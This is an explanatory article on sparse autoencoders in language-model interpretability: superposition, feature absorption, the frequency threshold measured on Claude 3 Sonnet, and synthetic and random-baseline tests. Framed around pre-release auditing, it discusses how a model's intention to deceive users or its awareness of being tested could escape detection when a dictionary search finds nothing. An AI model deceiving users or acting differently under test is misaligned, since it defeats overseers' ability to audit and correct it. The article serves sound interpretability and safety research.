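# Whether sparse autoencoders find the rare and always-on variables that matter for AI safety

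## How a sparse autoencoder works and why frequency matters

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts that a person can understand. Training produces a long dictionary of recurring patterns, which the researchers do not specify in advance. The SAE represents each internal state as a combination of a few of these patterns.

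Sparse autoencoders reached language models in 2023. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied them to a model with one layer, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) applied them to small models with several layers. The dictionaries were far larger a year later. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained one with 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) trained one with 16 million entries on OpenAI's GPT-4.

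Much of the interest in sparse autoencoders comes from AI safety. Someone who audits a model before release would like to know whether it intends to deceive its users or has worked out that it is being tested, and its answers alone may not be enough to tell. Templeton's group found dictionary entries for deception and power-seeking. But an auditor may also search a dictionary and find nothing, and how much the auditor can conclude from that depends on how sparse autoencoders work.

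### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's main channel, the residual stream, as a running sum. The sum starts with a vector that represents the token itself, and each layer adds the output of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and of an MLP block, which transforms the information at one token. A vector from the middle of the stack is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks.

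A feature is a variable that the model itself represents in these vectors, such as whether a text is in French. SAEs rest on the assumption that each feature is a direction, and that the feature is more strongly present the further the activation vector extends along it. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation, since researchers have found features that a single direction does not capture.

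Models seem to have more features than dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, they fit the extra features in by using overlapping directions, an idea that *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested in very small networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a simple example in which three colours share two dimensions. If their directions lie 120 degrees apart and only green is present, at strength 1, a reading along the red direction gives −0.5 instead of 0. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes that error. When red and green are both present at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, and there is no simple fix.

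*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this disturbance interference. It does little harm when the features that share dimensions are rarely active together, so superposition suits variables that are usually off. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues add that methods like sparse autoencoders can return readable directions even where there is no superposition.

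### The encoder, the decoder and the cost

Call the activation vector x. The SAE has n dictionary entries, or latents, usually many more than x has dimensions. An encoder turns x into a list z of n activation values, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights. Column i of D is the direction of latent i, and z_i says how much of that direction to add. The vector c shifts the encoder's values. The decoder bias b goes into every reconstruction, whichever latents are active. Whatever the SAE fails to rebuild, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small on average over a large body of text:

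‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_n)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, here L1, weighted by λ. Shrinking z and lengthening the columns of D to compensate would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so designers usually hold the columns at length 1.

For example, suppose x = (4, 5) and a dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that b is (1, 1), c is zero, and the rows of E equal the latents' directions. Subtracting b from x leaves (3, 4), so the encoder's values are 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If the SAE keeps only the largest, z is (0, 0, 5), and decoding gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) = (4, 5), which equals x. The first two latents, at 3 and 4, could also rebuild x exactly, but with two active entries instead of one and an L1 sum of 7 instead of 5.

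If we delete the latent (0.6, 0.8) from the dictionary and still allow only one active latent, the best choice is (0, 1) at strength 4. The reconstruction is then (1, 5), with a squared error of 9. A reader who looks only at the active latents sees an ordinary latent at a substantial strength and can't tell that a different direction was present.

If all three latents had stayed on, at 3, 4 and 5, the decoder would have overshot to (7, 9). The encoder needs some way to keep latents off, and researchers use four main ones:

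- **L1** charges for the total size of the activation values, as above. It also pushes the values of correctly active latents toward zero, which harms the reconstruction.
- **TopK**, which Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss needs no sparsity term.
- **BatchTopK**, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, pools the budget. In a batch of m tokens it keeps the m × k largest values overall, so one token may use a single latent and another more than eighty. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the competition within the batch.
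- **JumpReLU**, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below it become zero and values above it stay as they are. The loss charges λ for each active latent, however large its value.

An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active per token. It was below 300 in the SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had 34 million latents.

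Three related methods change what the dictionary reconstructs. A transcoder predicts the output of an MLP block from its input, so its latents describe the block's computation, whereas an SAE's latents describe activations. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers, or of several models, from one shared set of latents.

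### Activation density, splitting and absorption

Activation density, the fraction of tokens on which a latent is active, depends on the text as well as on the latent. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of their training tokens. In a corpus of Arabic newspapers, the same latent would be active on most tokens. An intention to deceive might likewise be very rare in ordinary web text but common in the situations an auditor cares about.

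Dead latents are at the bottom of the frequency range. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. Barez and colleagues mention a looser rule of thumb, an activation rate below 0.01%. The choice matters for rare concepts, because a latent that is active on one token in a million would normally count as alive under the first definition and dead under the second. Dense latents are at the top of the range. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines them as latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens.

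Even a latent with a plausible density may miss some instances of its concept. The Arabic latent missed several instances of the prefix "al-", and a different latent for Arabic script was active there. Feature splitting is a broader version of this, in which a larger dictionary uses several latents for what a small dictionary represents with one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with an uppercase "L". This split does little harm, because anyone who looks will find both latents.

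Chanin's group also described a worse case, feature absorption, which arises when one feature implies another, as "this word is *short*" implies "this word starts with S". An accurate encoding of the word would activate a latent for each feature. The SAE can instead activate one fewer latent by adding some of the "starts with S" direction to the latent for "short" and leaving the general latent off. Reconstruction stays perfect and the sparsity penalty falls.

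They first showed the effect in a toy setting with four known features and four latents. One feature was active on 25% of samples and the other three on 5% each. When the features varied independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the 5% features occur only when the 25% feature was also active, and the latent for the common feature stopped activating whenever the rarer one was present.

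The same gap appeared in a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One latent tracked words starting with S quite well but did not activate on "short". The latent for "short" pointed about a fifth as much along the "starts with S" direction as the general latent did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent, that latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested. So a latent can seem reliable on every example a person inspects and still miss arbitrary cases.

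### Rare variables and constant ones

Suppose that a variable is active on a fraction p of tokens, that a latent for it would lower the squared error by G each time, and that each active latent adds a penalty of λ. Ignoring interactions with other latents, the new latent lowers the average loss by p(G − λ). The benefit and the penalty both shrink with p, so the penalty alone does not disfavor rare variables, but competition for dictionary entries does. A latent for a variable active on one token in a hundred lowers the average loss by 100,000 times as much as a latent for an equally strong variable active on one token in ten million. If the dictionary has only one entry left, the common variable gets it, even if the rare one matters more to an auditor.

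A rare variable also gives an SAE few examples to learn from. Bussmann and colleagues trained on a billion tokens, in which a variable that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear about a hundred times. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. According to Barez and colleagues, when an SAE is retrained from a different random start, frequent and clear features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary considerably. A rare concept may therefore be missing from one dictionary partly by chance.

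A variable that is active on nearly every token has p close to 1, so it easily justifies a dictionary entry. But sparse autoencoders are designed for variables that are mostly off. A latent for an always-on variable is penalized on every token, or under TopK takes up one of the k places on every token. The autoencoder can reduce this burden by representing the variable in other ways, but each makes the variable harder to see. The unchanging part can go into the decoder bias b, which isn't penalized and which nobody reads as a concept. If the variable takes both positive and negative values, one latent cannot represent it, because activations are never negative. Sun and colleagues found that dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. The variable can also be absorbed. Because it is present whenever a rarer variable is, the latents for rarer variables can each carry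 a share of it.

Some always-on variables are mundane. Sun and colleagues give the example of position in the text, which is always relevant to what comes next. A goal that a model pursued in everything it wrote might also be always on.

### What a silent dictionary can mean

When an auditor searches for a variable and finds no latent for it, the model may not represent the variable, it may represent the variable without any latent matching it, or a latent may match but go unrecognised. Only the first case is reassuring, and the auditor can't tell from the search result alone which case applies.

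A search for a matching latent can fail for reasons other than frequency. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, attribute failed searches to the choice of representation, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data and the encoder's inaccuracy. They also warn that, because of feature splitting and absorption, an inactive latent does not show that the information is absent.

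Failures of recognition come from scale. Nobody can read millions of latents, so researchers have a language model label each one from passages on which it is active. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that also scores each label. The language model predicts from the label alone how active the latent will be on other passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among the labels for the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, "the number '5'", with an added note about names, scored 0.57, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, worse than no label. Because such labels are guesses, an auditor who searches them for the word "deception" may miss a latent that tracks it.

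A linear probe avoids much of this because it starts with one chosen concept. The researcher collects activation vectors x from examples with and without the concept, labels them, and fits a direction w and an offset a so that w·x + a is positive when the concept is present. The probe has no dictionary to fill and no sparsity penalty, so the concept can be rare in ordinary text as long as the researcher can supply examples. On the first-letter task, no SAE latent matched the probes of Chanin and colleagues, and Barez and colleagues report that supervised methods often detect known concepts better than SAEs do.

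Probes also help to tell the three situations apart. If a probe detects the concept in fresh examples and no latent does, the dictionary has missed information that is present. If the labelled examples pick out a latent that tracks the concept but has an unrelated label, the dictionary has captured the concept and nobody has recognised it. If the probe fails too, the concept is more likely to be absent, though only as a linear representation at the layer probed. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence because it shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

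A probe needs labeled examples. Someone must already have thought of the concept and have examples known to contain it, which are the hardest thing to get when the concept is a hidden intention. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore advise starting with a probe when the target is known, and see a stronger case for an SAE in open-ended discovery. If that kind of search finds nothing, the auditor has no labels to check the result against.

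## Which concepts received a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers can measure how much a dictionary misses by choosing concepts the model certainly knows and counting how many have a latent. Templeton and colleagues first measured this directly on Claude 3 Sonnet, using three SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, all trained on the residual stream at the model's middle layer.

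For each concept, *Scaling Monosemanticity* gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents most active on the final token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote a label for each latent. A person judged whether any label named the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent tracked. For example, a label that read "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, while "especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

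Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. But in their largest SAE, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, so roughly 13 had no latent that the procedure could find.

Some of those 13 boroughs may have had a feature anyway. The procedure checked only the top five latents on a single token and relied on model-written labels, so it could have missed a latent that ranked sixth or had a vague label. It is also possible that the middle layer does not have a separate direction for each borough, since a correct list of boroughs shows only that the information is somewhere in the model. A probe for each missing borough would have helped settle which explanation applied.

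### The frequency threshold

Chemical elements that often appear in the training text almost always had a latent, and elements that are rare or absent there did not. This suggested that a concept's frequency affects whether it gets a latent. Templeton's group then studied elements, cities, animals and foods (fruits and vegetables), with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose single-word names that have few other meanings and range from very common to very rare. They estimated how common each concept was by searching for its name, with a space on either side, in a stand-in for the SAE's training text.

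In all four categories, the larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts. The frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have a latent was also roughly the same in each category. For all three SAEs, it was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. The number of alive latents is much smaller than the size of the dictionary in the largest SAE, where about 22 million latents were dead:

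| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Alive | One over the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many alive ones, and the threshold fell by a factor of roughly 11. When the researchers rescaled each SAE's results by its number of alive latents, the three curves nearly coincided. The shared curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of frequency, so the threshold is the middle of a slope. Some concepts slightly rarer than 1 in 12 million have a latent, while some slightly more common ones don't.

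Some elements had a latent in the largest SAE but none in the smallest. Because all three SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same model, this is good evidence that the model represented those elements and the smallest SAE missed them. Poor labels are unlikely to explain the difference, since the labelling procedure was the same for all three.

Templeton's group speculate that the threshold comes from Zipf's law, which says that the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as common as the first. If an SAE gives its N alive latents to the N most common concepts, the rarest concept to get one has a frequency proportional to 1/N. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers some support. The latents' activation frequencies roughly followed a power law across the middle of the range, with an exponent between −1.00 and −1.20, where Zipf's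 law would give −1. The least active latents fired even less often than the power law predicts.

### What the measurement leaves open

The word search is a crude measure of frequency. For example, it counted every use of "lead" as a mention of the metal. A search that requires a space on both sides presumably also missed names followed by a comma or a full stop. A latent can also be active where the name is absent, since many of the country latents in the same SAEs also activated on descriptions of the country. The threshold therefore refers to how often a word appears, which is only loosely related to the latent's activation density.

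The reconstruction can also contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that two broader latents, one for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York state, would together specify New York City. An auditor could miss this combination because neither label mentions the city. To find it, the auditor would need to know in advance which latents to read together.

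The study also could not tell whether a concept lacked a feature because it was rare in the SAE's training data or because it was rare in the model's. The SAEs were trained on a mixture of text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's pretraining data, so words that were rare in one were also rare in the other. The model itself may have only weak features for elements that seldom appeared in its pretraining data. This could fully explain why all three SAEs missed some concepts, but not why the smaller SAEs missed concepts that the largest one found. If the limit came from the SAE's data, researchers could retrain it on text that is rich in the concept, but if it came from the model's pretraining data, there may be little for any SAE to find.

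### What it would take to find rarer concepts

A concept that appears once in a billion tokens is about 80 times too rare to have an even chance of a latent in the largest SAE, which has about 12 million alive latents. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion alive latents to have an even chance of including the concept. If 65% of its latents were dead, as in the largest SAE, it would need almost 3 billion in total. Templeton's group expected better training methods to reduce the share of dead latents.

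The SAE would also need more data. Suppose it needs 100 examples of a concept to learn a latent for it. It would then need 1.2 billion tokens for a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens, and 100 billion for one that appears once in a billion. If the required number of examples is fixed, whatever its value, the data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so 80 times as many latents and 80 times as much data would take about 6,400 times as much compute.

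Choosing the size of a training run to save compute also makes rare concepts harder to learn. When Templeton's group looked for the way to reach a low loss with the least compute, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. An SAE designed this way would therefore train on fewer examples per latent as it grew, but learning rare concepts requires more.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that an SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its dictionary stops changing, so a low reconstruction error may not mean that it has had enough data. They trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens of activations and compared the smaller runs with the largest. For Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction at 25 million tokens was already close to the 500-million-token result. But in a BatchTopK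 SAE with about 16,000 latents, only 2% of latents closely matched one in the largest run after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. These percentages cover all latents together, so they don't show whether the rare ones settle last.

Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary go to finer versions of concepts that a smaller one already covers. The smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, each more specific. But the two larger SAEs also had a group of latents for earthquakes, with nothing similar nearby in the smallest. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training Claude 3 Sonnet had.

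### Olah's argument about unresolvable features

Two months after the study, Chris Olah, one of its authors, argued in an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that most of a model's features may be too rare for SAEs ever to find.

The largest SAE, with 12 or 13 million alive latents, had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude had also learned about small coffee shops there and could answer questions about where streets cross. Olah assumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If the model has a feature for each of them, it has at least a hundred times as many features of this kind as the SAE found, and the extra ones are correspondingly rarer in the data. Similarly, Claude had learned who Olah was, but the researchers were a long way from finding a latent for him. A model might also have features that are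 each used to recall one memorised passage, and these could be very numerous and extremely rare.

Olah called such features the "dark matter" of interpretability and compared dictionary learning to a telescope. The first SAEs showed only the brightest stars, the most common and important features, and better SAEs show fainter ones. But a large share of the features may remain undiscovered unless someone finds a method orders of magnitude more efficient. Olah thought this possible but very uncertain.

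By the threshold rule, an SAE would need over a billion alive latents to capture features a hundred times rarer than those in the largest SAE. The inference from what a model knows to which features it has is weaker. A model could answer questions about a coffee shop without having a direction reserved for that shop. It might combine features for the street, the kind of business and the words in the name, much as two broad latents can specify New York City. Olah's count would then overstate the number of missing features, though an auditor would still have to recognise the combination.

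Olah also remarked that the rare features are less important because they are uncommon. They do have less effect on the model's output on average, but they are not necessarily less important to an auditor.

Rarity also makes existing latents hard to check. In the same collection of notes, other Anthropic researchers tried to measure sensitivity, meaning how often a latent activates when its concept is present. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each, about 20 million tokens, and rate how relevant each snippet was to four concepts. One was the Golden Gate Bridge, which has a well-studied latent in the largest SAE, but the snippets contained too little text about the bridge to measure that latent's sensitivity.

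### Later evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated the study on a newer commercial model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) ran the closest later test in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, and they are more optimistic about larger dictionaries. They proved, under idealised assumptions, that larger SAEs recover more of the most common features in their training data. They then trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

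About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger dictionary, and more common latents were more likely to have one. The researchers also looked for latents that matched known hierarchies, such as regions and cities or groups of species. On average, the two largest dictionary sizes matched best at every level. In some cases a general latent disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned as it grew further. This supports Templeton's finding that larger dictionaries reach rarer concepts, and it suggests that some of the damage from splitting is temporary. But the largest of these dictionaries had about 1% as many latents as were alive in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE, and the researchers did not look for a frequency threshold at one over the number of latents.

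Two other studies measured how much less consistently SAEs learn rare latents than common ones. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether SAEs find the same latents each time, compared independently trained SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small open model. The researchers paired latents across the SAEs and measured how similar their directions were, with 1 meaning identical. Average similarity rose steadily with how often the latents were active, from 0.51 for the 127 rarest to 0.96 for the 33 most frequent.

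*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found a similar pattern in 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. On average, a latent from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others, but many reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group hardly ever did. Latents in the smaller group were active less often. They also mattered less for reconstruction, even compared with stable latents of similar frequency. Barez and colleagues give a lower general figure, with fewer than half of latents often staying the same between runs. They add that combining several runs makes the results more robust but takes more computing power. For an auditor, a failed search in one dictionary is therefore weaker evidence than the same failure in several.

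### From nouns to intentions

The threshold is based only on things with names, such as elements and cities. Unlike these, an intention to deceive is not easy to count, and a prompt cannot end with its name.

The frequency effect probably isn't limited to nouns. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a failure on a visual attribute, birds with purple underparts. None of the four images retrieved for this concept showed such a bird. The researchers say the SAE had too little to learn from because very few pictures in the collection had the attribute. This is a single example from image models, but it fits the general argument about competition for dictionary entries, which doesn't depend on the kind of concept.

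The numerical threshold is harder to apply to abstract states such as intentions. The four categories of nouns may share a threshold because their features are about equally strong, and an abstract state could be stronger or weaker. An intention might also persist for a thousand tokens, whereas a city's name takes up one or two. An intention that arose once in 12 billion tokens and lasted for a thousand would be active on one token in 12 million. But a thousand neighbouring tokens from one conversation are much less varied than a thousand separate mentions, so the SAE might learn a feature for the conversation instead of the intention.

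Templeton's group found latents for deception, which isn't surprising because deception is a common subject in fiction and news. The model's own intention to deceive a user is a different variable. It would arise mainly when the model is acting as an assistant, and the SAE's training text contained no conversations in the format used for Claude. The intention might therefore have almost never occurred in that text, in which case adding latents would not help the SAE find it.

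Templeton and colleagues found that their latents often covered both general discussion of a subject and specific instances of it. For example, one for security vulnerabilities activated on articles about them and on code that contained them. Some latents also activated on matching images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. The researchers called these observations very preliminary. If the pattern held for deception, a latent learned from common material, such as stories about liars, might also activate in the rare case when the model itself lies. The borough and element counts can't test this possibility because they only show whether a latent exists for a named thing, and an auditor needs to know whether the latent activates when the model is in the state itself.

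## Synthetic data where the true features are known

In Claude 3 Sonnet, rare concepts tended to lack a latent, but the study could not show why. The training objective may favour dictionaries that omit rare concepts, in which case even perfect training would leave them out. Or a dictionary that includes them may score better on the objective, and training may fail to find it, which researchers could hope to fix. These explanations are hard to tell apart on a real model, because nobody has a list of the features that a perfect SAE would find. Researchers have therefore worked out the best possible dictionary for simplified features, and trained SAEs on artificial activations built from features they chose.

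### Why the best dictionary leaves out rare features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as the division of N latents among the features. They assume that each latent is active only when one particular feature is present, and that different features occupy perpendicular directions. Real features overlap, and absorption violates the first assumption, so this is an idealisation. It makes the average loss a simple sum:

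p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

Here p_i is the fraction of tokens on which feature i is present, and n_i is the number of latents it receives. L_i(n_i) is the loss that remains on those tokens, including the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. The n_i must add up to N.

In the simplest case, every feature is either off or on at strength 1. A feature with no latent adds a squared error of 1 whenever it is present. Giving it one latent removes that error but adds the sparsity penalty λ, and a second latent doesn't reduce the loss further. If feature i is present with probability p_i, giving it a latent therefore lowers the average loss by p_i(1 − λ). For λ below 1, the best dictionary of N latents covers the N most frequent features, which fits the frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet.

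The argument also applies to features that differ in strength, as real ones do. If a feature of strength m occurs with probability p, missing it leaves a squared error of m² each time it occurs, so a latent for it lowers the average loss by p × m², ignoring the penalty. A latent for a feature ten times rarer than another lowers the loss by the same amount if the rarer feature is √10, or about 3.2, times as strong. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens is about 80 times too rare for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE, so it would have to be about nine times as strong as a typical feature at the frequency threshold to get a latent.

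### When a common feature takes many latents

Some features take more than one direction to represent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, arranges concepts such as days, colours and temperatures along curved shapes called feature manifolds. Moving an activation along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's output smoothly.

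An SAE can represent a manifold by tiling it, with each latent active on one small region. When Michaud's group trained SAEs on points around a circle, each latent was active along one arc. With more latents, the arcs were shorter and the loss was slightly lower. If the manifold appears often enough in the data, these slight improvements can lower the overall loss more than a first latent for a rare feature would.

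To see when this matters, suppose the ith most common feature has a frequency p_i proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n_i^−β, where n_i is the number of latents it has. When β is small, the loss falls slowly and extra latents keep bringing small gains. In the best division of latents, one more latent would bring the same gain whichever feature it went to. The gain for feature i is proportional to p_i × n_i^−(1+β), so n_i must be proportional to i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β).

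When β is smaller than α, γ is greater than 1. The most common features then take a fixed share of the latents, however large the dictionary becomes. The last feature to be found is the one whose allocation has fallen to about one latent, which gives the number of features found, D(N):

D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary 1,000 times as large would find only about 126 times as many features. When β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, as in the simple case.

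A single manifold can be enough to cause this. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature a manifold, with a β far below α, and made all the others on/off features. A simulated SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, and its other 97 million latents tiled the manifold.

### Whether real models behave this way

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open, though some of their evidence is reassuring. When they trained SAEs on points on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, the loss kept falling past 10,000 latents. These points are all the same distance from the origin, but a real feature can vary in strength, so its distance should vary too. When they let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. A feature with eight dimensions would then take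 about 16 latents rather than millions.

They also looked for signs of tiling in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Tiling should produce many latents that point in almost the same direction. Some of the SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a near-duplicate, and in the one SAE they examined closely, all the duplicates were dead. SAEs for an image model had more near-duplicates, but these might simply be redundant copies.

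Their estimate of α is less convincing. The frequencies of Gemma Scope latents fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the slope equals −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative, which is in the harmless range. The steeper slopes of −1.00 to −1.20 in the study of progressive coding would give an α between 0 and 0.2. Neither measurement is decisive, because tiling would flatten the slope by replacing one common feature with many latents that each fire less often.

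Bhalla's group found more tiling in practice than the experiments with varying distance suggest. They trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and counted the latents needed to reconstruct each manifold. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. In the manifold for calendar years, some latents tracked the final digit and others the decade. They also found that latents for the same manifold need not point in similar directions, which weakens the evidence from near-duplicates.

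So common manifolds probably do take up more latents than necessary. The harmful case requires the number of latents they take up to keep growing as the dictionary grows, but Bhalla used only two dictionary sizes, 8 and 16 times the width of the model's activations. The simulation with 3 million features shows what could go wrong, but there is little evidence that it describes current SAEs.

### Training on 3,200 known features

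The argument so far has assumed that training finds the best dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up the active features, about 20 on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so they had room for every feature.

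They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own, so general features tend to go into the smallest one. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always equals the average activation.

In the first test, every feature was active on 0.625% of samples. The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three autoencoders recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

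Frequency can't explain this failure, since no feature was rarer than any other. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents in each sample leaves less room for alternative representations. Interference between features probably matters too. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 add noise of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 to a reading along any other direction. By this estimate, about 40 inactive features look at least as strong as a typical active one on every sample. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows theoretically that, under certain assumptions about how features share dimensions, the solution that minimises the SAE's loss shrinks the features with the most interference, and some of them vanish.

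The second test used feature frequencies more like those in real models, from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 316,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Matryoshka found a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

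Because the features vary so widely in frequency, a reconstruction score depends little on the rare ones. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE that found only this 43% could reduce its error very little by learning the other 1,800 or so features. That may explain why TopK stopped where it did, but not why the other three stopped so much earlier.

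TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others without explaining more of the variance. In data this crowded, reconstruction error hardly distinguishes a mostly wrong dictionary from a much better one, which is a weakness of the objective. A useful follow-up would start a BatchTopK SAE from the true directions. If training moved it away from them, the problem would be the objective. If it stayed there with a lower loss than the original run, that run had failed to find the better solution.

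### Random baselines on real models

The true features of a real model are unknown, so researchers rely on indirect measures of SAE quality. Korznikov and colleagues tested these measures on SAEs that they had deliberately restricted from learning. In one baseline they froze the decoder at random directions, and in another they froze the encoder the same way. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, they let training adjust the directions but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

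They trained these on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with ordinary SAEs. The table gives results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant latent, and guessing would score 0.50. Editing measures whether swapping latents can change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

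| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic labels for the soft-frozen SAE also predicted whether a latent would be active on a passage almost as accurately as labels for the fully trained SAE (88% against 90%).

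Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results somewhat when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. No single baseline does well on everything, since the frozen decoder has the best probing score and the soft-frozen decoder has the best editing score. Across all the models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any feature. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 leaves much less freedom, but it lowered probing only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

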